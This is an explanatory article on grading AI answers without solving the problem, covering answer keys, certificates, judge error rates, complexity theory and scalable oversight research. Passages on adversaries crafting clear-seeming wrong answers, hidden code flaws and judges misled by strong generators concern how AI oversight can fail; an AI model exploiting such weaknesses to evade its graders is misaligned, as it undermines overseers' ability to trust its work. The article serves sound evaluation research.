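# Grading AI answers without solving the problem: answer keys, rubrics, evidence and cheap checks

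## What it means to grade an answer without solving the problem

Grading an answer means deciding whether it is right, or how good it is. Other AI systems now do much of this work for AI-written answers, because people are slow and costly and a single benchmark can produce thousands of answers to mark. Researchers call a language model that does the marking a judge. The system that wrote the answer is the generator. In blind grading, the judge sees only the question and the answer. Often, though, it also has something to check the answer against. Solution-independent grading, which means judging an answer without having to produce a correct one, usually depends on such help.

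Suppose two generators are asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). One answers 3, which is correct, and the other answers 0. A blind judge can calculate the area itself with the standard formula and compare each answer with its result. But if it drops a minus sign, it gets 0, rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. A judge with an answer key (a correct answer supplied from outside) can grade both answers by comparing them with the key, without doing any geometry.

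GPT-4 actually dropped that minus sign when it wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational questions. Its answer for this triangle was that the area is 0 and no triangle exists. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that the reference answers to 15 of MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. A judge that faithfully compared answers with the faulty triangle key would have failed every generator that got the area right.

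A grader can also reject the answer 0 without the key or the formula. If the area were 0, all three corners would lie on one line. But every point on the line through (0, 0) and (3, 3) has equal coordinates, so (−1, 1) is not on it. This is a partial check, because every correct answer passes it but some wrong answers, such as 4, pass too.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function, *J*(*x*, *C*), that takes an item to grade, *x*, and a context, *C*, and returns a verdict. In blind grading, *C* contains only the question. The other methods differ in what *C* contains, who supplied it, and how far it can be trusted.

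### The assumption under test

It seems natural that a grader can be no better at judging answers to a problem than at solving it. Krumdick and colleagues compare a judge that cannot see the right answer to a student marking an exam question they could not answer, without a key. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) states the idea as a hypothesis: "to grade, one must first be able to answer". In its model, such a judge solves the problem itself, correctly with some probability *c*, and its verdict depends on whether its solution agrees with the answer being graded, so it accepts a correct answer only as often as it would have found that answer itself.

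There is evidence for this hypothesis in blind grading. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that models are better at finding the first wrong step in a solution when they can solve the problem themselves. But *Competence, Not Accuracy* confines its model to tasks with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. How much of the hypothesis holds when a grader has such help is still an open question.

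If graders always had to be able to solve a problem to grade answers to it, nobody could rely on a weaker grader to evaluate a stronger system. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that, for judges without a key, the signal gets poorer as the gap in ability between judge and generator widens. The same limit would apply to human graders in any field where AI systems overtake them. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The problem affects training as well as test scores, because developers also train models on graders' verdicts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one further.

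The assumption already fails in at least one setting. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an extension of an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every inference. Lean's checker can't discover such a proof, but it can confirm this one because the Lean file is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. He also notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed a retraction, while several without one had.

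### What a grader can have to go on

Help comes in six main forms.

- An answer key, which papers also call a reference answer, gives the judge a correct answer or solution and leaves it to decide whether the generator's answer amounts to the same thing.
- A rubric is a list of criteria with points, written for one task; mathematics contests call it a marking scheme.
- A source is the document or record that an answer should agree with; in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) two raters could reliably grade answers to legal questions without specialised legal expertise, because they had the relevant legal documents and the official answers beside them.
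- A program-run check puts the answer through a computer test, for instance by running submitted code on inputs whose correct outputs the tester already has.
- A step-by-step check follows the reasoning from line to line; the instructions for judges in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), written for olympiad problems without a key, tell the judge to list the milestones a complete solution must reach and to spread seven points over them.
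- A formal proof puts every inference into a language that a program can verify; *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, counts a problem as solved only if two independent proof checkers accept the submission, and uses no model as a judge.

The line between grading with help and solving the problem is not always clear. In the olympiad instructions, the judge must find the milestones "from the problem alone" before it marks anything, and someone who can do that well is already partway to a solution.

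### Doing the hard work in advance

Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. The AI researcher Jason Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that people can also create this asymmetry by "front-loading" some of the work. A competition mathematics problem may be hard to mark, but anyone with the answer key can check a final answer at a glance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once somebody has written test cases that cover the problem well, a computer can check any submission quickly, as on the programming-exercise site LeetCode.

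Preparation is done once, so the time it adds per graded answer falls as more answers are graded. For their benchmark BFF-Bench, Krumdick and colleagues had experts write 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. They then collected 960 answers from six models, so preparation took ten minutes per graded answer. With a hundred models, it would have taken 36 seconds. Preparation can also allow less capable models to do the grading. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had a leading model read exam papers once to extract the questions and scoring standards, then used cheaper models for all the repeated grading.

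In BFF-Bench, the expert who wrote the answer key solved every problem so that the judge didn't have to. Experts make mistakes too, and an error in the key can make the verdict wrong for every answer compared with it, while a mistake by a judge working without a key affects only one verdict. The 15 faulty MT-Bench references are therefore worse than 15 ordinary grading errors.

Preparation may also help with only some answers. Wei gives the example of a request to name a Dutch footballer. With a list of famous Dutch footballers, a grader could confirm many answers immediately, but a name missing from the list could still be correct, so the grader would have to look it up.

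Sometimes nobody has to solve the problem to produce an answer key. BrowseComp, for example, is a set of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's question writers started with a fact they already knew and added conditions to single it out. They checked that up to five simple searches did not find the answer, and made a question harder if another person could find the answer within ten minutes. The writer never has to do the long search, but without doing one cannot fully rule out that another fact also meets the conditions.

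The research group Epoch AI goes further in its *FrontierMath* project on open problems, where nobody had the answers when the benchmark began. It started with 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and chose only problems whose proposed solutions a fairly simple program could check. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly test whether a given polynomial has the symmetry, but no known technique could find one. AI systems have since begun to solve these problems, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits GPT-5.4 Pro with the first success.

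Here the preparation is to state precisely what a solution would look like and write a program to recognise it, which takes expert work and can go wrong. Epoch AI warns that a program may accept something that falls short of what the mathematician had in mind. Some of its checks are deliberately partial. When a problem asks for a construction that works for every positive integer, the program can only try the submitted method on a selection of large, hard cases. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) therefore treats the program's acceptance as provisional, and a solution enters the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

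### Measuring how good a grader is

A judge that returns yes-or-no verdicts can fail by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, and a judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

Suppose eight of ten answers are correct. A lenient judge accepts all ten. A strict judge accepts six of the correct answers and rejects the other two, along with both wrong ones.

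| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the truth | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| True positive rate | 8/8 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| True negative rate | 0/2 = 0.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.875 |

The two judges are equally good by raw agreement. But the lenient judge could have reached its score without reading any of the answers, and it will score well on any set where most answers are correct.

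This happens with real judges. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models checked feedback that AI systems had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of these judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so missing most of it barely lowered their agreement with human experts. A judge at exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything (92.5%), and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its agreement with the experts works out at roughly 82%, so anyone choosing a judge by agreement would have discarded the one that was best at spotting errors.

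*Beyond Case Law* compared a model's verdicts on GPT-4o's legal answers with human verdicts. The model and the human raters both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The model rejected another 10.8% that the raters had accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they had rejected. Its true positive rate was therefore 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and its true negative rate was 27.1/28.0, or 0.97. Raw agreement was 88%, lower than the 91% in the feedback example, but balanced accuracy was far higher, at 0.91. The model erred towards strictness, for instance by failing answers that were accurate but incomplete.

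Many papers instead report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The lenient judge in the table would score 0. Kappa improves on raw agreement, but *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that, unlike the two error rates, it still shifts with the proportion of correct answers in the set.

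Collot and colleagues also show why the rates matter to anyone comparing two generators. The score a judge reports is made up of the correct answers it accepts and the wrong answers it lets through:

reported score = TPR × true score + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true score)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Write this out for two generators, subtract, and the reported gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR + TNR − 1). For a judge with rates of 0.96 and 0.25 the multiplier is 0.21, and a real improvement of ten points shows up as about two.

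The distortion also changes direction with the quality of the generator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7. It flatters any generator whose true score is below 75% and marks down any generator above that. A true 50% comes out as 60%, a true 90% as 84%. Anyone who knows the two rates can undo this by solving the equation for the true score:

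true score = (reported score + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Lee and colleagues estimate the rates from a sample of answers that people have labelled right or wrong, and they assume that people can do this labelling. When people can't assess the answers unaided, the labels would have to come from another source, such as an answer key built backwards from a known fact or a computer-checked proof.

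## When checking is cheaper than solving, and when it is not

Computer scientists have a theory of which problems have answers that are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. One such problem is the subset sum problem.

Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers in the set {3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2} add up to exactly 9. Anyone who is told that 4 + 5 = 9 can confirm it with one addition, but without that answer they have to search. Six numbers allow only $2^6$ = 64 selections, so the search is short, but every extra number doubles the count. With 100 numbers there are about $10^{30}$ selections, while confirming a proposed one still takes at most 99 additions.

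The pair 4 and 5 is a certificate for the answer "yes", and so is the triple 2, 3 and 4, since both add up to 9. A grader who has either one doesn't need to know how anyone found it.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

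In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group in almost no time by looking up all 44,850 pairs. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. This problem, subset sum and tens of thousands of others are NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

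### Why "no" is harder to certify

No selection from the set above adds up to 30. The number 34 is too big, and the others total only 26. Showing that 13 is impossible takes slightly more work. Again, 34 is too big. If the selection includes 12, the rest must add up to 1, but the smallest number is 2. If it leaves out 12, the remaining numbers total 14, so it would also have to leave out numbers that add up to 1, which is impossible for the same reason.

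Both arguments depend on the particular numbers. Nobody knows a type of short argument that works for every set and every total the set cannot reach, and most theorists doubt that one exists. For a large set, the best available proof may be the record of a very long search. Subset sum is still in NP because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, the definition requires certificates only for "yes" answers.

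Claims that something exists often have certificates, but claims about all cases often do not. One crash proves that a program can crash, but no single run can prove that it never will. If a generator submits a route through fifty cities and says it is under 1,000 kilometres, a grader can check the claim by adding up the distances. The route alone gives the grader almost no evidence that a shorter one doesn't exist.

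There are exceptions both ways. If a program eventually halts, the number of steps it takes is a simple certificate, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and confirm that it stops. But the number can be so large that no computer could finish the run. In the other direction, a single mathematical proof can settle infinitely many cases.

### Where the theory stands

Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, which would make solutions to NP-complete problems harder to find than to check. Nobody has proved this, and Fortnow still described the question as open in a post of 3 December 2026. If P and NP were equal, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a computer could then, in principle, efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long.

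In November 2026 Anthropic published a Lean-verified proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. As Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof shows that the number of these operations needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. It does not settle whether P = NP.

Another result from autumn 2026 bears on the size of the gap between finding an answer and checking it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three parts, as in "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". An assignment that works is a certificate, and one pass through the list confirms it. Trying every assignment of *n* variables takes about $2^n$ steps. Cook (2026), in *The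 Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an algorithm from 1985 that reduces this to roughly $1.618^n$, which is still exponential.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was the conjecture that such improvements must stop somewhere. It said that there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest problems. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. According to Fortnow's account in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes

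$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, multiplied by a polynomial factor. The exponent still grows with *n*, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so no constant *c* can survive.

Both algorithms also count the solutions, as Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states for its own. A count of zero establishes a "no", so the time needed to reach a "no" has also fallen below exponential. A record of the computation would still be far too long to serve as a short certificate.

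For 3-SAT, then, finding a solution no longer takes exponentially more time than checking one, though as far as anyone knows it still takes more than polynomial time. The improvement also grows very slowly with the number of variables. If the constant hidden in the formula's "O" were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would equal *n* at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every assignment. It would not fall to half of *n* until there were $2^{256}$ variables, or about $10^{77}$. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that existing solvers use.

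The refutation also doesn't provide faster algorithms for other NP-complete problems. Any subset sum problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but Fortnow explains that the translation adds so many variables that the saving disappears. Earlier in October, *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (Ye and Li, 2026) had reduced the best time for subset sum from $2^{n/2}$ to $2^{0.499999n}$. This broke a theoretical barrier, but for a hundred numbers it lowers the exponent only from 50 to 49.9999.

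All these results describe the hardest problems of each size, as the size grows, so a grader can't use them to determine how hard a particular exam question is. Many large 3-SAT problems are easy for existing solvers, and a polynomial-time check can still be too slow to use.

### Wentworth's objection

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people draw the wrong lesson from P and NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that NP-complete problems are harder to solve than to check therefore implies only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

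Wentworth's counterexample uses computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. One commenter on the post mentions a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. A grader would have to know whether those axioms are consistent to know whether the program halts.

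The dispute matters to anyone who wants to delegate work to AI systems and check the results. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this point. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and that if so, delegation is workable in a deep and general sense.

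Several people replied that the halting example compares two different jobs. Someone writing a halting program can choose an easy one, while the checker has to deal with any program submitted. A commenter makes the same point with sand. You can easily make a pile more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches. If someone else brings a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to check that it qualifies, though you could also ask for a taller pile.

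*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) finds that producing a string can be easier than checking one in formal grammars, the sets of rules that define programming languages, among other things. A generator that may produce any grammatical string can apply the rules until it has one. A parser, which works out a string's structure, must handle any string it is given, and for the most expressive grammars no algorithm can always tell whether a string is grammatical. Much of the generator's advantage comes from being free to choose its string. If it must express a particular meaning in a particular form, its task can be as hard as parsing, or harder.

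Another commenter objects that the halting example leaves out the certificate, the information an NP checker receives with a solution in order to confirm it. A grader could require a proof that each program halts, and send back any program whose proof was missing or too hard to follow. The same approach works for another example in the thread, a number made by multiplying two large primes. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to know that it has this form, but whoever made it can provide the two primes.

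This policy lets a grader avoid hard cases, but it also rejects correct answers that arrive without enough support. The true positive rate therefore falls, while the true negative rate can stay high. Many websites make a similar tradeoff. They do not let users enter ordinary HTML, the code of web pages, because harmful HTML is hard to recognise. Instead, they offer a simpler format that lets users do less but is much easier to make safe.

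But a grader can only send back an unclear answer if it notices that the answer is unclear. A commenter in the thread replies that the real difficulty begins with an adversary who looks for answers that seem clear but are wrong. The grader then has to handle every possible input after all, because the adversary will pick one on which it fails. The same commenter doubts the everyday examples that make checking look easy. Reviewing a paper, for example, takes less work than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

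The answer to this rejoinder again relies on claims of existence. It may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but once somebody points one out, it is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack. An overseer could therefore use other AI systems to look for flaws and check only what they report. The commenter who proposes this looked at entries to the underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

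Others in the thread were not persuaded. Confirming one flaw after another never establishes that none remain. If some flaws were hard to recognise even after an explanation, people might not know about them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that no such flaws exist. The contest entries are one place to look for examples, but human programmers wrote them, and the question is about systems that may be better than people at hiding flaws.

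### When checking costs as much as solving, or more

Most grading doesn't involve halting programs or deliberate deception. For ordinary work, Wei describes a range from tasks like sudoku, which are easier to check than to solve, through tasks where checking and solving take about the same effort, to tasks where checking takes more.

Wei lists adding two 900-digit numbers among the tasks that take nearly as much work to check as to solve. To check the sum, a grader has to read all the digits, and adding them takes little more work than reading them. A shortcut is only possible when solving takes much more work than reading the question and the answer, as in matrix multiplication, where Freivalds' algorithm can test a product without repeating the calculation. Wei's list also includes some data-processing programs, because following someone else's code can take as long as writing it.

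Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, because a checker may need ten minutes in a library to refute a false date that took a second to write. The gap is even larger for a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this is good for people in general.

These reversed cases compare checking with proposing an answer, not with solving the problem. A writer would also have to look things up to make every statement in an essay true, and nobody can reliably invent beneficial diets in a minute. In the halting example, by contrast, the writer can produce a correct answer every time with no effort. For a grader, though, the comparison with proposing is often the one that matters, because AI systems can propose essays and diets in any quantity, and each one needs checking.

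Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check corresponds closely to the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's example of a task with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. A program can test whether a proposed arrangement fits, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. The list comes from what Wei calls verifier's law, the argument that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. That is why the list includes speed and ranking. A grader who only has to mark one answer correctly needs neither, and could wait a week for a pass-or-fail verdict.

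### A model that can check but not solve

The theory above is about algorithms, and a language model might still need to learn to solve a problem before it could judge solutions. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) using Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once and follows only the network's links. Finding one is NP-complete, but checking a proposed trip only requires confirming that it includes every point once and that each step follows a link.

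The researchers started from Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Each training example contained a network with at least one Hamiltonian cycle and two orderings of its points, only one of which formed such a cycle. The models learned to give the correct ordering a higher score.

The researchers built two kinds of scorer. An explicit reward model adds a small scoring layer to the language model. An implicit reward model has no separate layer and scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The implicit model is more interesting here because it uses the same probabilities to judge answers and to write them.

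The explicit models ranked the correct ordering higher in 98.0% of pairs on networks they had not seen in training, and the implicit models did so in 99.3%. The implicit models produced no correct Hamiltonian cycles when asked to write them, even for networks in their training data.

Razin and colleagues also prove that, in general, an implicit reward model can score correct answers higher than wrong ones without being likely to write them. It only has to make correct answers more likely than they were before training. Suppose the original model would write a certain correct cycle once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If training makes that cycle ten times more likely, and makes wrong answers no more likely, the cycle gets a clearly higher score even though the model would still almost never write it.

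So a grader does not need to be able to solve this task to judge answers to it. However, the experiment's conditions were favourable. The models trained on labelled examples, and every network had a cycle, so they never had to recognise a network without one. Every wrong ordering also includes at least one step where there is no link, which gives the model a specific error to detect. And the models only had to choose the better of two answers.

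### Why choosing an answer is easier than verifying one

Suppose a question asks for 347 × 289 and gives two options, 100,283 and 100,280, one of which is right. The last digits, 7 and 9, multiply to 63, so the product must end in 3. That rules out the second option, so the first is right. A grader who sees only the answer 100,283 can make the same partial check, but it proves much less, because wrong answers such as 100,293 also end in 3. To verify a single answer, the grader has to rule out every possible error.

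*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses sets to distinguish verifying an answer from answering a multiple-choice question. A question has a set of correct answers, which may be very large because one fact can be worded in many ways. Verifying an answer means deciding whether it belongs to that set. Answering a multiple-choice question only requires telling one member of the set apart from a few wrong answers, and any feature that separates them is enough.

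Some of those features have nothing to do with the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options, it reached 41%, where guessing would give 10%. Both tests therefore contain shortcuts, though a model that sees the question may not use them.

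They also compared formats on hard questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. When a model writes its own answer, a program can reliably check it. Multiple-choice results for the same model agreed poorly with those checks, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option for a problem it had failed to solve.

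A judge that is good at comparing answers may therefore be less good at passing or failing them. For example, a judge might give the right and wrong answers to an easy question scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and those to a hard question 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no pass mark accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones, because the wrong answer to the easy question scored higher than the right answer to the hard one. The 99.3% in the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is a ranking score of this kind, and does not give the models' true positive or true negative rate.

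### Conditions for cheap checking

Checking tends to take much less work than solving when three conditions hold. The first is that the grader has a complete specification, which states everything a correct answer must do. Subset sum has one, but software often doesn't. Wei remarks that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working, and this is true if "working" means that photos load and messages arrive. If it also means that nobody can steal the users' passwords, the layperson's test leaves out most of what needs checking.

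The answer also needs either a short certificate or local errors, which the grader can find by looking at one small part at a time. A Hamiltonian cycle has both, since the cycle is its own certificate and a false one includes a link that doesn't exist. In an essay, a false statement is a local error, even if looking it up takes a while. But if the essay misleads by leaving out an important fact, every sentence in it may be true, and the grader has to know the subject to notice what is missing.

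Finally, the grader needs access to the information required to check the answer. A grader can test a proposed cycle using only the network's list of links, or a proposed sum using only the numbers in the set. A claim about a confidential contract is easy to check with the contract and may be impossible to check without it. Nobody will have the information to judge the bison and broccoli diet until people have eaten it for years.

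## How well a model grades with no help

A blind judge on BFF-Bench, the business and finance benchmark, has to grade answers to questions like this one. On 1 April 2023 Abigail signs a two-year lease on some telephones, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 on 31 March in both 2024 and 2025. How does the lease affect the accounts for 2023? Under a simplified accounting rule for certain leases, the $21,000 total is spread evenly over the two years, which makes the expense for the nine months in 2023 $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of that, so the accounts must show $4,875 as owed.

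If a generator answers "$7,875 and $4,875", the figures themselves don't help a judge confirm them. As with the triangle, the obvious way to grade the answer is to solve the problem and compare, and a judge that can't apply the accounting rule will probably reject the answer.

### Questions the judge got wrong

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a judge's own ability matters. They used 1,200 answers from six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o. Of these, 960 answered BFF-Bench questions and 240 answered the MT-Bench questions whose faulty keys the researchers had corrected. Three people marked each answer and failed it if any part was wrong. For the finance questions, the markers were the professionals who had written the benchmark. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers that got no clear verdict, leaving 1,036.

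Five of the six models then acted as judges; the sixth, Gemma 2 2B, could not keep to the required format. Each judge graded the answers with no key, with its own answer as the key, and with a key written by a human. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa (0 means chance-level agreement).

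| Judge | Questions it got right, no key | Questions it got wrong, no key | Questions it got wrong, own key | Questions it got wrong, human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a key, every judge agreed less with the humans on questions it had answered incorrectly itself, though the difference was small for Yi. GPT-4o's agreement on those questions was 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.14, which is barely distinguishable from chance. A human-written key raised it to 0.81.

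The own-key column is the best clue to how the judges work. If a judge normally grades by solving the problem and comparing answers, giving it its own solution should change its grading little. It made almost no difference for GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Yi. Llama and Qwen did slightly better when given their own wrong answers, but the margins of error overlap.

Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs between the two groups of questions. That may be why GPT-4o, with a human key, agreed better with the markers on questions it had got wrong (0.81) than on those it had got right (0.59). The same problem affects the comparison between the first two columns of figures, but not the rise from 0.16 to 0.81, because those two figures cover the same answers to the same questions.

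A human key seems to help because it is correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together scored 0.46 with no key and 0.69 with a human one. They scored 0.61 when the keys were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were correct, and 0.21 when the keys were human ones that the researchers had deliberately falsified. A correct key can also matter more than the choice of judge. The small Qwen 2.5 7B graded better with a human key than GPT-4o did without one.

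### Hard problems and strong generators

A low kappa doesn't show whether a judge is rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges made each error. They used 15 models, each as both generator and judge, and 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about texts. Every model wrote 64 answers to each problem, and the judges graded a sample of these answers without a key. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models.

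The judges accepted more of the correct answers as problems became easier. Their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues looked at individual verdicts and suggest that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which would explain the pattern. Such a judge accepts fewer correct answers to hard problems because it solves fewer of those problems correctly. It can still reject most wrong answers, because it accepts one only if it reached the same wrong answer itself.

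When a stronger model wrote the answers, grading models accepted a slightly larger share of the correct ones but rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B.

Re-solving doesn't easily explain this drop. The researchers compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so Qwen2.5-72B graded answers to the same problems each time and was equally able to solve them. To accept 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers by re-solving, it would have to make the same mistakes most of the time. The two models share a developer and may share some mistakes, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend.

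The individual cases suggest that the reasoning given with an answer affects how well judges grade it. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then argue consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. A weak one is more likely to contradict itself, which a judge can notice without knowing the right answer. Judges therefore seem to both re-solve the problem and read the solution, and a well-written wrong solution can mislead them.

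Better solvers were usually better judges, but how much better depended on the problems. On problems that the 15 models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability. On mathematics problems that they solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, it levelled off at around 0.65, even for the strongest judges. On equally hard questions about texts, judges did worse than random guessing.

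Most of these models answer without much reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models in a mode that reasons at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the others, these two got better at rejecting wrong answers as problems got easier. They were still worse at catching errors made by strong generators than those made by weak ones.

### What an acceptance is worth

Someone who uses a judge usually wants to know how far to trust an answer that it accepts. This depends on the judge's two rates and on *p*, the share of the generator's answers that are correct. The reported score, which Lee and colleagues correct, adds together the correct and the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Dividing the correct part by this total gives the share of accepted answers that are correct:

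$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

Suppose a generator writes 200 answers, half of them correct, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9, so it accepts 90 of the correct answers. If it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Llama-3.1-8B, it also accepts 32 wrong answers, and 90 of the 122 accepted answers, or 74%, are correct. If it rejects only 17%, it accepts 83 wrong answers, and 90 of the 173 accepted answers are correct. That is 52%, barely above the 50% that were correct before judging.

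The same arithmetic is simpler in odds. A judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/(1 − TNR). This factor is 2.8 for the judge that rejects 68% of wrong answers and 1.08 for the one that rejects 17%. At a balanced accuracy of 0.5 the factor is 1, so acceptance gives no information about whether the answer is correct.

In practice the stronger generator would also get more answers right. If 80% of its answers were correct, the judge with the 17% rejection rate would raise that to 81% among the answers it accepted. Users could trust those answers fairly well, but almost all of the accuracy would come from the generator.

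### Judging one's own family

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus *p*. With half the answers correct, the gain is 24 percentage points for the judge that rejects 68% of wrong answers and 2 points for the one that rejects 17%. To test the measure, they had models answer each problem repeatedly, up to ten times, until a judge accepted an answer. Verifier gain was a good predictor of how much the final answers improved.

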